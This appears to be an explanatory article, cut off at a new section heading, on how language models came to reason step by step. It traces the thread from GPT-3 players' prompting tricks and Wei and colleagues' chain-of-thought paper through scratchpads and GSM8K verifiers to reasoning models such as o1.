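# How language models were trained to reason step by step: from worked examples in prompts to OpenAI's o1 and after

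## What a chain of thought is and why it can improve an answer

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) brought the term into general use with *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used it to mean a series of reasoning steps in ordinary language that lead to the answer. In their standard example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. A model can answer "11" immediately, or it can first write that two cans of three make six and that five and six make eleven. The technique began as a way of wording prompts. Developers later trained models on such chains and then, with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, rewarded models for chains that end in correct answers. It is hard to say how much of the resulting ability comes from the examples and how much from the reward.

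### Next-token prediction and the stages of training

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. OLMo 2 1B, for example, is a small open model with about a billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a configuration of it with a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens and 16 layers, which run one after another to compute the probabilities. To produce text, the software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A chain of thought is produced in the same way, so each word of it becomes part of the input for every later word.

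Training starts with pretraining on a very large collection of web pages, books and code (about four trillion tokens for OLMo 2 1B). At each position in the text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. The result is a base model. Mid-training continues this process on a smaller, selected collection, often with a larger share of mathematics, code and text laid out as instructions. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final tuning, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than the final tuning.

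In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue next-token training on chosen examples of the behaviour they want. For reasoning, *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) describes these examples as triples of a question, a written rationale and an answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only the question and the answer. The model writes its own chain of thought, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference answer, and training makes the responses that passed the check more likely. Some developers add preference tuning, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model family trained in this order.

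The training stages differ a good deal in their learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reruns the later stages for OLMo 2 1B. The learning rate starts at about 0.000074 in mid-training and 0.00003 in supervised fine-tuning, and is 0.0000005 in reinforcement learning, roughly 150 times smaller than at the start of mid-training. Small updates can add up, so this difference doesn't settle where an ability comes from, but it is a reason to ask what the model could already do when reinforcement learning began.

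### Which chains the model writes, and how it answers given a chain

Call the question x, the chain z and the answer a. A model that writes before it answers can reach the same answer by many different chains, and the probability of that answer is a sum over all of them:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z)$$

Here p(z|x) is the probability that the model writes chain z when given question x, and p(a|x,z) is the probability that it then gives answer a, given both the question and the chain. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) builds a training method on this formula. There are far too many possible chains to compute the sum directly, but sampling gives an estimate. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues interpret self-consistency, the popular method of sampling many chains and taking the most common final answer, as a way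 of finding the answer with the largest total probability.

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to reasoning models, which write their chain between special markers. The paper distinguishes the sum from the probability that the model gives answer a without a chain. The two are easy to confuse, but the same model can do well on one and badly on the other.

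Training can change how often a model writes a sound chain of thought, or how often it answers correctly given the chain. In an invented example, a model writes a sound chain 60% of the time, and answers correctly 95% of the time after a sound chain and 5% of the time after a flawed one. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. Answering correctly after every sound chain would raise its accuracy only to 0.62, while writing sound chains 90% of the time would raise it to 0.86.

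In current reasoning models, most of the room for improvement does seem to be in the chains. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave problems from AIME, a hard American school competition, to Qwen3-32B, a downloadable reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They cut each finished chain short and forced an immediate answer. When they kept the first 25, 50 and 75 percent of the chain, the model answered 13.3, 33.3 and 60.0 percent of the problems correctly. The kept part already stated the correct answer in 15.8, 38.3 and 68.3 percent of them. These figures are so close that the last step, from chain to answer, looks like little more than copying. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points on any model or test they tried, which fits, because a model that only has to find the sentence with the answer doesn't need the sentences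 in order.

### One multiplication, directly and in steps

Suppose the question is 47 × 36. A model that answers directly has to produce 1,692 right after the equals sign, and every partial product and carry has to happen inside the layers, unwritten. A model that writes steps can do this:

47 × 30 = 1,410  
47 × 6 = 282  
1,410 + 282 = 1,692

Each line is easier to predict than the result of the whole calculation. When the model reaches the addition, 1,410 and 282 are already in its input, so the written tokens act as working memory. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) makes the same point in terms of the formula, describing a chain as useful when p(a|x) is harder to model than the two factors it splits into.

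The steps have to be small enough, though. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) shows a very small model's output on 983 × 43. All six partial products are right: 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9. But the model then answers 43,992 instead of their sum, 42,269. The format made it add all six numbers at once, without a running total. In the formula's terms, the chain z was correct and the error arose in p(a|x,z). *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) uses training chains that do include a running sum, written out as the partial products accumulate.

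### A fixed amount of serial work per token

A more general argument also applies to the multiplication example. Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all positions in parallel but needs the output of the layer before it. A 16-layer model therefore performs 16 layers of work in sequence before it emits a token, whether the question is ten tokens long or ten thousand. A longer question adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers. The model can do more work in sequence by writing a token and feeding it back in, because the next pass can then build on the result of the last one. A chain of 500 tokens allows 500 passes in sequence.

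He and colleagues tested this on an almost purely sequential task. An object has 60 possible orientations, and the model is given a list of rotations to apply in order and has to name the final orientation. (Mathematicians call this the word problem of the group A5.) Complexity theorists believe that no computation of fixed depth can beat guessing once the list is long enough. Small four-layer transformers that learned to write the current orientation after every rotation got every test item right, on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the experimenters replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%, about the 1.67% (1/60) expected from guessing. Networks that wrote no chain could track the orientation for about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Accuracy was also at the level of guessing when the chain gave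 the orientation only at regular intervals instead of after every rotation.

So the content of the tokens matters, and extra tokens alone help little. Wei and colleagues had found something similar in 2022 with a cruder control. They prompted the model to write a row of dots, as many as there were characters in the required equation, and it did no better than when prompted for a direct answer. The dots give the model more positions to process in parallel, but they don't carry results from one pass to the next.

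In a test on ordinary mathematics, replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of four reasoning models by 0.52 to 0.60 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by 0.82. With filler, accuracy on MATH-500 was still 0.13 to 0.33, highest in the largest model, so a fair number of these problems need no chain. But these models learned to answer after a chain and might do badly just because it is missing. Nobody knows how well a single pass could do on MATH-500, so we can't conclude from the drop that the chain was indispensable.

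*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) recounts a 2021 result that avoids the first half of that objection. A model with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, after fine-tuning on written solutions, and 5.2% after fine-tuning to give the answer without steps. The training matched the test in both cases, yet the score with steps was still about four times as high. The result doesn't show whether the model was incapable of answering directly or whether training just failed to teach it how.

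### What a transformer can express and what training finds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the length of its chain. Earlier work had shown that with no chain, a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can handle. If the number of written tokens grows with the logarithm of the input length n, little changes. Merrill and Sabharwal put the limit at problems solvable in logarithmic memory, and a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, gives a tighter bound within TC⁰. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to n, the transformer can imitate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps track of which of a fixed number of states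 it is in. A finite automaton can do the rotation task. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

Most of this follows from one pair of inclusions, where t(n) is the number of written tokens and CoT(t(n)) is the class of problems that some transformer can solve with that many:

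$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

The left half means that whatever a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, does in t(n) steps, some transformer can do by writing about t(n) tokens. The proof constructs a transformer in which each written token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. To find the symbol at a given position on the tape, the transformer looks back through its own output for the last record made there. It uses its written text as in the 47 × 36 example, but the construction works for any algorithm.

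The construction assumes an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer looks up earlier positions) and a slightly altered normalisation step. The claim that a chain adds power also rests on conjectures that most complexity theorists accept but nobody has proved. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even TC⁰ = P has not been ruled out.

A bigger gap lies between these theorems and a trained model. The proof shows that some setting of the parameters works, but training starts from a different setting and improves it in small steps, with no guarantee of reaching one that works. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their positive results do not imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. The negative results do apply to trained models, because they show that no setting works.

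Written steps can help a transformer learn a calculation that it can then do without them. Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers, giving it only the questions and the answers. It got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. It learned the digits at both ends but got stuck on the middle ones, which depend on many pairs of digits at once. A twelve-layer transformer did no better. The researchers then trained the same two-layer network with written steps, deleting eight tokens from the front of the chain at each round of training until none were left. That network reached 100% accuracy while writing only the answer, which showed that two layers were enough for the calculation.

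Computer scientists have proved a similar result for parity, the task of determining whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of bits is odd or even. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) states that, without supervision of the intermediate steps, no iterative learner with a reasonable number of samples and queries does meaningfully better than chance. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) recounts proofs that transformers learn the task efficiently when the steps are supplied.

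Written steps can therefore let a model do more serial computation when it answers. During training, they can also give it intermediate results that it might never have found on its own. A reward for correct final answers doesn't supply those results, and the model can't learn from the reward until it happens to write a chain that reaches a correct answer.

### Prompted, fine-tuned and reasoning models

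People say that a model "uses chain of thought" in at least three situations, two of which are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting a model to write steps leaves its parameters unchanged. The worked examples or the instruction are part of the input x, and the model stops writing steps when they are removed. Fine-tuning changes the parameters through next-token training on written solutions, which are usually short and in textbook style. The model then writes similar solutions without any examples in the prompt.

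A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before every answer without being asked to, often trying an approach, checking it and starting again. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to do this through reinforcement learning. The term also covers models that learned it another way, such as those in He and colleagues' experiments that were fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek-R1.

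Wei and colleagues found that prompting for steps helped only in models of around 100 billion parameters, but that finding was about prompting the models of 2022 and doesn't apply to all reasoning models. One reasoning model that depends heavily on its chain in the erasure experiments has only 1.5 billion parameters.

### The tests, and what pass@k measures

Research on step-by-step reasoning often uses three collections of mathematics problems. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, like the one about the tennis balls, that take a few steps of arithmetic. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from a larger set of school competition questions in algebra, geometry, number theory and other subjects. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, for strong high-school students. Each paper has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A year's two papers have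 only 30 questions in total, so one question changes the score by more than three percentage points.

A program can check the final answers on all three, which makes such problems convenient for both testing and assigning rewards, but it doesn't check the chain that led to the answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had led one model to correct answers on GSM8K and found that 48 were sound and two had reached the answer by luck.

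Because a model samples its tokens, it can solve a question on one attempt and miss it on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, which for one question is just p(a|x) with the correct answer in place of a. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the score on a test is the average over its questions. Here are two invented models on a test of two questions:

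| | Chance per sample, question 1 | Chance per sample, question 2 | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.94 |

Model A is the better choice for someone who wants one answer. Model B is less reliable on any single try, but it can solve both questions, while model A never solves the second no matter how many times it tries. Training that turned B into A would raise pass@1 and lower pass@8, so a paper that reported only pass@1 would make the training look like a clear improvement.

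Random guessing can also produce a high pass@k when k is large. On an AIME question, a program that guessed whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would have a pass@1 of 0.001 and a pass@1,000 of about 0.63.

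## Prompting a model with worked examples

A prompt is the text a model receives before it starts to write. In 2020 OpenAI showed that GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, could take on a new task when the prompt contained a few pairs of questions and answers. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. It required no further training, but Wei and colleagues describe it as weak on problems that need reasoning, and often not much better in larger models. When the example answers included written steps, models did better on these problems, and larger models gained more. Players of a computer game used a similar method a year and a half before Wei and colleagues published theirs.

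### Arithmetic in a text adventure

According to *NN Inner Monologue*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2021), users of GPT-3 discovered in July 2020 that it could solve multiplication problems when they set up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem a step at a time. When they asked directly for the answer, GPT-3 usually got it wrong. Gwern credits early users of OpenAI's API, through which programmers sent GPT-3 their own prompts, and players of AI Dungeon, a game in which the player types what a character does or says and a language model continues the story. The game's "Dragon" setting ran on GPT-3 at the time.

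Gwern also keeps a dated reading list, the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*. Its 2020 entries include screenshots from 4chan, an anonymous message board. In one set, players get GPT-3 to reason by talking to Holo the Wise Wolf, a character from a Japanese novel series. Another screenshot shows arithmetic inside a scenario from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. On 17 July 2020 kleptid, a Twitter user, posted that GPT-3 also seemed able to check candidate answers one by one. Another user, blixt, found it helpful to have GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses.

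A screenshot shows that the model got the answer right once, but not how many attempts came before or how much the player contributed. A longer record from the same year, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly* (Robertson, 2020), gives some idea of both. Robertson used AI Dungeon to have GPT-3 add up a list of numbers. In the opening question, Robertson told GPT-3 that the answer had two steps, then prompted it again when it explained the first step badly. Robertson then ran two copies side by side, one to return the first number in the list and one to keep a running total. This worked after two re-rolls, which replaced replies that weren't answers with fresh samples, though GPT-3 still struggled to add large numbers.

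Robertson called the idea unoriginal. A reader who pasted in the same opening question got a muddled reply. Another commenter predicted that the most widely shared demonstrations would be the ones that best hid the human's work in the prompt, but saw only a little such hiding in Robertson's demonstration.

The players were also using a modified version of GPT-3. On 2 August 2020 AI Dungeon's creator, Nick Walton, explained on Twitter (nickwalton00, 2020) that the company had fine-tuned the model on text adventures, cut its replies off at certain points and given it only about the last 1,000 tokens of the story. So the game can't show what plain GPT-3 would have done, although Gwern credits API users, who used GPT-3 without the game, with the same discovery.

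### Parascandolo's trials at OpenAI

Researchers at OpenAI were trying similar prompts by 2021. In the company's recorded talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), Giambattista Parascandolo, one of the researchers behind o1, reviewed slides from one of his first research meetings there. In one problem, a shop sells 29 7-kilo bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, and the model had to find how many kilos it sold that day. GPT-3 answered 46, the number of bags. When Parascandolo asked it to think about the problem first, it calculated 203 kilos for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and gave the correct total of 322.

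His other examples were less clear-cut. When he told GPT-3 that someone had a clarinet, a piano and a dog, it often counted only one musical instrument. When he asked it to think first, it split the problem up but said that a piano was not an instrument, and again answered "one". It counted two only when he asked it to break the problem down step by step, and even then not every time.

In another trial, GPT-3 had to count the items in a long list. It answered 20, but the correct number, as Parascandolo remembered it, was 14. He found that the model had given the right answer a probability of only 2%. When asked to go step by step, it went through every item and arrived at 14. The 2% was the probability of answering correctly without intermediate steps, so it didn't indicate that the model could do the task with them.

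Parascandolo picked these examples to make a point, but he also plotted accuracy on math problems against the number of attempts, and instructions such as "think step by step", with no worked examples, raised performance a lot. He found that the resulting chains were neither robust nor long. He thought this was partly because people rarely write down their inner monologue, so the training text contains little of it.

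### Who found it first

In April 2026 Alex Reisner, a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, brought the players' story to a wide audience in an article he lists as "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'". In his summary, the AI industry is just copying a trick that 4chan gamers came up with in 2020.

As a claim about prompting, this is well supported. Gwern's directory lists nothing earlier on getting a model to work in steps through the prompt alone, and it dates the academic papers on the subject to 2021 and later. *NN Inner Monologue* says that several groups then "rediscovered" the trick, beginning with EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective. The reference list of Wei and colleagues' paper includes no forum posts, but it does include a 2021 paper on prompting by Reynolds and McDonell, whose methods Gwern's directory also links to under the heading "serializing reasoning".

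However, the idea of having a model write out its steps is older than GPT-3. In 2017 Ling and colleagues trained models to write explanations in ordinary language for algebra problems, and Wei and colleagues credit them with pioneering the approach. Parascandolo's trials came after the players' and became public only in 2024, but they show that people at OpenAI took the effect seriously before the well-known papers appeared.

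The players couldn't establish how large the effect was, which models and problems it held for, or what caused it. Wei and colleagues measured all of this on standard tests, with controls, which is a different kind of contribution from discovering the effect. "Copying" is also a poor description of o1. In the same 2024 talk, Parascandolo's colleague Ahmed El-Kishky said that prompting gives the developer little control over how the model thinks, whereas OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to use its chain of thought well.

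### Eight worked examples

Wei and colleagues, who worked at Google, wrote eight worked examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five sets of math problems. (The fifth, AQuA, is multiple choice and had four examples of its own.) The paper opens with an illustration that needs only one example. In shortened wording, the two versions of the prompt and the replies look like this:

| | Without steps | With steps |
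|---|---|---|
| Question in the worked example | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have now? | The same |
| Answer in the worked example | The answer is 11. | Roger started with 5 balls. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| New question | The cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. How many are there now? | The same |
| Model's reply | The answer is 27. | The cafeteria had 23 apples and used 20, so 23 − 20 = 3. It bought 6 more, so 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

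The prompts differ only in the answer about Roger, and neither contains an instruction to reason. The model continues the text in the format it has just seen, so in the right-hand column it writes out the step 23 − 20 = 3 before giving the answer.

PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved about 18% of the GSM8K problems when prompted with ordinary examples and about 57% when prompted with eight examples that included worked steps. The best earlier result, 55%, came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on written solutions to such problems and combined with a verifier, a second model that ranked its attempts. These scores are from 2022, for models that didn't write steps unless a prompt led them to.

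Reasoning steps helped most on hard problems. On SingleOp, which contains math problems that take one operation, they made little difference or lowered accuracy. Results outside mathematics were mixed. PaLM with steps scored 75.6% on StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water. The best earlier system had scored 69.4%. When judging whether sentences about sports were plausible, PaLM with steps scored 95.4%, compared with 84% for a sports enthusiast working unaided. On CSQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, steps added almost nothing.

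In most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, writing out steps lowered accuracy. The small models wrote fluent reasoning that didn't make sense. To find out what changes with size, Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. They attributed 20 to misunderstanding the question, 18 to a missing step and seven to other faults. PaLM 540B got many of the same problems right. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces there are in 4 feet of wire. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted 4 feet to 48 inches and divided by 6 to get 8.

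Gwern offers a simple explanation of why size matters so much. If a model gets each step right with probability P, and one wrong step ruins the answer, it gets n steps right with probability Pⁿ. It therefore solves a five-step problem 95% of the time if P is 99%, 59% if P is 90%, and 17% if P is 70%. A small model may follow the format perfectly and still gain nothing, because it makes too many mistakes. The calculation is crude, since a model can recover from a mistake and steps differ in difficulty, but it explains how a steady improvement per step can look like a sudden jump in the final score.

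In some of its wrong answers, the model had set the problem up correctly but made an arithmetic mistake. When Wei and colleagues used a Python program to recompute the equations in the finished chains, accuracy rose considerably on most of the math benchmarks.

### What the controls rule out

A model that writes out steps produces an equation, generates more tokens and has relevant text in its context when it answers. Any of these might explain the improvement. Wei and colleagues tested each explanation separately on GSM8K, using two Google models, PaLM 540B and LaMDA 137B.

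Examples that show only an equation before the answer helped on sets of one-step and two-step problems but hardly at all on GSM8K, so the equation can't be the whole benefit of showing full steps. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model can't translate GSM8K's questions into an equation in a single step. In their illustration, someone playing ping-pong scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6 when prompted with equations only. With steps in ordinary language, it found 4 × 1.25 = 5 for the second period and gave the correct total, 9. The equation is a mistranslation because it takes a quarter of the minutes instead of the points, but its value happens to be 9, so LaMDA also got the arithmetic wrong.

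The row of dots was a test of whether extra tokens alone would help, and it did no better than answering directly. But neither model had learned to do anything useful with dots, so the result doesn't rule out that training could teach a model to do so.

In the remaining control the worked examples gave the answer first and the steps afterwards. Accuracy stayed at about the level of ordinary examples. I find this the most informative of the controls, in the sense that it leaves the prompt almost unchanged:

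 the same reasoning text is there, only in a different place. So the presence of that text can't be what helps, and neither can any mathematical knowledge it calls up. The model has to write its own steps before it commits to an answer.

### One sentence in place of the examples

In May 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues removed the examples from the prompt. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, they began the answer with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. They then gave the model the question again, along with the reasoning it had written, followed by a phrase to prompt the final answer, because without examples the model had no set format for ending its response.

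This sentence raised the score of a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step arithmetic problems. Irrelevant or misleading sentences in the same position had no such effect. Worked examples still gave higher scores on both sets, but this sentence produced a large part of the improvement without containing any mathematics.

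Kojima and colleagues' prompt contained no examples, but their sentence may have worked so well partly because the model had already trained on step-by-step reasoning. Gwern names InstructGPT, the family of instruction-tuned models that included this one, as a case where fine-tuning had itself encouraged step-by-step answers.

### Sampling many chains and voting

Wei and colleagues had the model pick the most probable token at every position, which gives one chain per question. In March 2022 Xuezhi Wang, one of those colleagues, and others proposed self-consistency, which samples many chains and takes a vote on their final answers. With PaLM 540B and the same kind of worked examples, self-consistency raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

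Voting works when the wrong chains reach different answers. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 40% of its chains, and the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong answers. A single chain is more likely to be wrong than right, but among 40 chains the right answer gets about 16 votes and each wrong answer gets about four. If 30% of the chains are right and 45% reach the same wrong answer, voting will usually pick that wrong answer, and sampling more chains makes this more likely.

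The examples and the parameters were the same in both cases, so the size of the improvement also shows that PaLM could already write sound chains of reasoning for many problems it got wrong when it wrote only one.

### What the worked examples contribute

A worked example might teach the model how to solve a type of problem, or only show it what kind of text to write next. Much of the evidence from 2022 favours the second explanation. Kojima and colleagues' sentence contains no method. The wording of the examples didn't matter much for arithmetic either. Two more of Wei's co-authors wrote their own steps for the same eight questions, and the original annotator wrote a terser set. The team also drew three sets of eight examples at random from GSM8K's training problems, with solutions by crowd workers. Accuracy varied, but every set beat ordinary examples by a wide margin.

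Later in 2022, Boshi Wang and colleagues tested this most directly in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, by rewriting the steps in the worked examples so that the reasoning was invalid. For the tennis balls, an invented version might be: "Roger has 5 balls and 2 cans, and 5 − 2 = 3. Each can holds 3 balls, and 3 + 8 = 11." The answer is right, but the steps don't support it. Given such examples, the model still reached 80 to 90% of its performance with valid ones, and the reasoning it wrote was coherent. Performance depended much more on whether the steps in the examples were relevant to the question and in a sensible order.

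That percentage understates the importance of valid reasoning, because a model also solves some problems without any steps. If PaLM 540B had kept 80% of its 57% score on GSM8K when given examples that teach the wrong mathematics, it would have scored about 46%. It would have lost 11 of the 39 points that the steps had added, but kept most of the benefit.

Gwern suggests that a model imitating ordinary text tends to answer immediately, even when it could have worked the answer out in steps, because most writing doesn't show its working. On this view, worked examples make the model more likely to write out the steps, which it does using what it learned in pretraining.

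The evidence for the other explanation comes mostly from less familiar procedures. In *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, Akyürek and Akyürek (2022) gave Codex, a relative of GPT-3 for writing code, three worked examples of column addition and tested it on 100 pairs of numbers of each length. With numbers in the usual notation, worked examples did no better than plain questions and answers. When they put commas between the digits, plain examples failed and worked examples helped a great deal, though accuracy stayed below what plain examples had achieved in the usual notation.

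With the commas in place, Akyürek and Akyürek removed parts of the steps to see which ones mattered. Writing out each digit and each carry made a large difference. Labelling the carry to distinguish it from two other numbers helped at every length they tried, including seven-digit sums, which were longer than any in the prompt. It made little or no difference whether the prompt began by calling the model a perfect calculator or a robot. Two prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning without giving examples failed.

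Wei and colleagues found similar cases. In one task, the model has to say whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone. Accuracy was 99.6% with one annotator's examples and 71.4% with another's, compared with 50% with ordinary examples. They also tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two co-authors couldn't write examples that worked, but with a third co-author's examples the model solved the task perfectly. If the examples only prompted the model to write out steps, all three should have had about the same success.

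The two bodies of evidence are compatible if the content of the steps matters most when the model doesn't already have a procedure for the task. School word problems are common in training text, so a faulty example or a single sentence is enough to get the model to use a procedure it already has. Addition with commas between the digits is rare, so the prompt has to supply the procedure. Akyürek and Akyürek's comparison comes closest to testing this directly, because it changes only the notation and keeps the sums the same. But the test was small and used one model, and the work on invalid steps used other tasks and damaged the examples in other ways.

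A model can also apply a procedure from the prompt to cases the examples don't cover. Wei and colleagues asked for the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn", and used only two-word names in the examples. PaLM 540B could then handle names of three and four words, though less accurately than names of two. With examples that gave only the answers, it failed on the longer names. Models far below 100 billion parameters could not carry out the procedure, even though the examples spelled out every step and the models only had to repeat the steps with new letters. To get smaller models to work in steps, developers had to change the models' parameters.

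## Fine-tuning on written solutions

Supervised fine-tuning can use thousands of worked examples, rather than the handful that fit in a prompt. The hard part is getting enough good solutions. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers took them from exam websites, paid people to write them, generated them with programs, and finally had models write their own.

### Solutions from exam websites

Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 algebra problems with written solutions. They started with 34,202 multiple-choice problems of the kind found in the GMAT and GRE, two admission tests for graduate study. Crowd workers then wrote another 70,318. Each worker saw five problems, picked one, and wrote a similar problem with a new solution. The dataset, called AQuA, later served as one of the tests for chain-of-thought prompting.

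The model was a small recurrent network, a design older than the transformer. It wrote its solution word by word, but at any point it could apply one of 22 operations and insert the result. For example, when asked for the probability of drawing two kings from a pack of 52 cards, it could take 52 from the question, compute that there are 1,326 ways to draw two cards, and write that number into the solution. The model chose the right answer from five options 36.4% of the time. Comparable networks without the operations scored between 20% and 21%, no better than guessing. Most of the problems the model solved needed only one or two operations.

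The data didn't include the operations to use, so the training program had to search for a sequence of them that produced the right text. A written solution gave this search a target every few words. When the final answer was the only target, there were too many possible sequences, and the model failed to learn the task.

### Scratchpads

When a calculation has a known procedure, a program can generate the written solutions, so people don't have to. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained transformers on such text and called the space for the steps a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad contains two steps: 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with no carry. The answer, 86, comes after them.

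Researchers fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 addition problems with numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models that wrote out their steps in a scratchpad learned to add, while models that had to answer directly failed even at the largest size. On problems with nine- and ten-digit numbers, which weren't in the training data, the scratchpad models improved steadily with size, while the models that answered directly failed completely.

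Predicting what a Python program will output is a harder test, because every program is a different procedure. The scratchpad lists each line as it runs, along with the values of the variables after it. With training data from only 374 programming tasks, the model got 5.1% of the test tasks right using the scratchpad and 10.3% using direct prediction. Nye and colleagues then had the model write about 17,000 more programs, ran them, and trained on the recorded steps. The scratchpad's score rose to 17.3%, while direct prediction fell to 5.1%. Adding more recorded programs and millions of single lines of code raised the scratchpad's score to 26.6%. Many of the model's programs didn't do what the task asked, but they were still sound training data because the Python interpreter recorded correctly what each one did.

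A model trained with a scratchpad sees more information during training, and that alone might explain its advantage. To check, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned addition with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. These models did no better than models that had never used a scratchpad, so most of the benefit came from writing the steps at answer time. Bai and colleagues' multiplication network kept its ability without the steps, but the researchers had removed them a few tokens at a time.

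### GSM8K and its verifier

No program prints the solutions to word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found AQuA repetitive and poorly checked, so they paid people to write GSM8K. Freelancers wrote the first thousand problems, and workers at the data-labelling company Surge AI brought the total to 8,500. The writers could start from draft questions generated by GPT-3. They had to explain their working as fully as possible, in their own style. Other workers then solved every problem, and the team repaired or discarded those where the answers differed. In a later check on a smaller sample, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems.

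In a typical solution, Beth bakes 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies, which makes 8 dozen, or 96 cookies. Divided among 16 people, that is 6 each. The team also marked the calculations in the training solutions. When a fine-tuned model writes one of these marks, a calculator fills in the result, so the model mostly has to set up the calculation.

Even so, GPT-3 models fine-tuned on these solutions did poorly. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that, with the same training data, a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems. *TinyGSM* (2023) later reported 81.5% with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, a verifier, and a large set of training solutions written by a stronger model.

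As the model trained repeatedly on the same data, its accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) kept rising for many passes, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts was right (pass@100) peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply. The model became overconfident, and its attempts covered fewer different solutions.

Cobbe and colleagues therefore stopped fine-tuning after two passes and trained a second model, the verifier. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. The verifier learned to predict this label from the question and the solution. For each new problem, the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier rated highest. A model with 6 billion parameters and a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier.

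The verifier gives a score after every token, which shows where in a solution the score falls. In one example it gave a low score to a solution with faulty reasoning but a correct answer, although its training labels would have marked such a solution correct. But a small verifier worked surprisingly well with a large generator, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that verifiers often relied on fairly coarse cues.

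### Steps in instruction tuning
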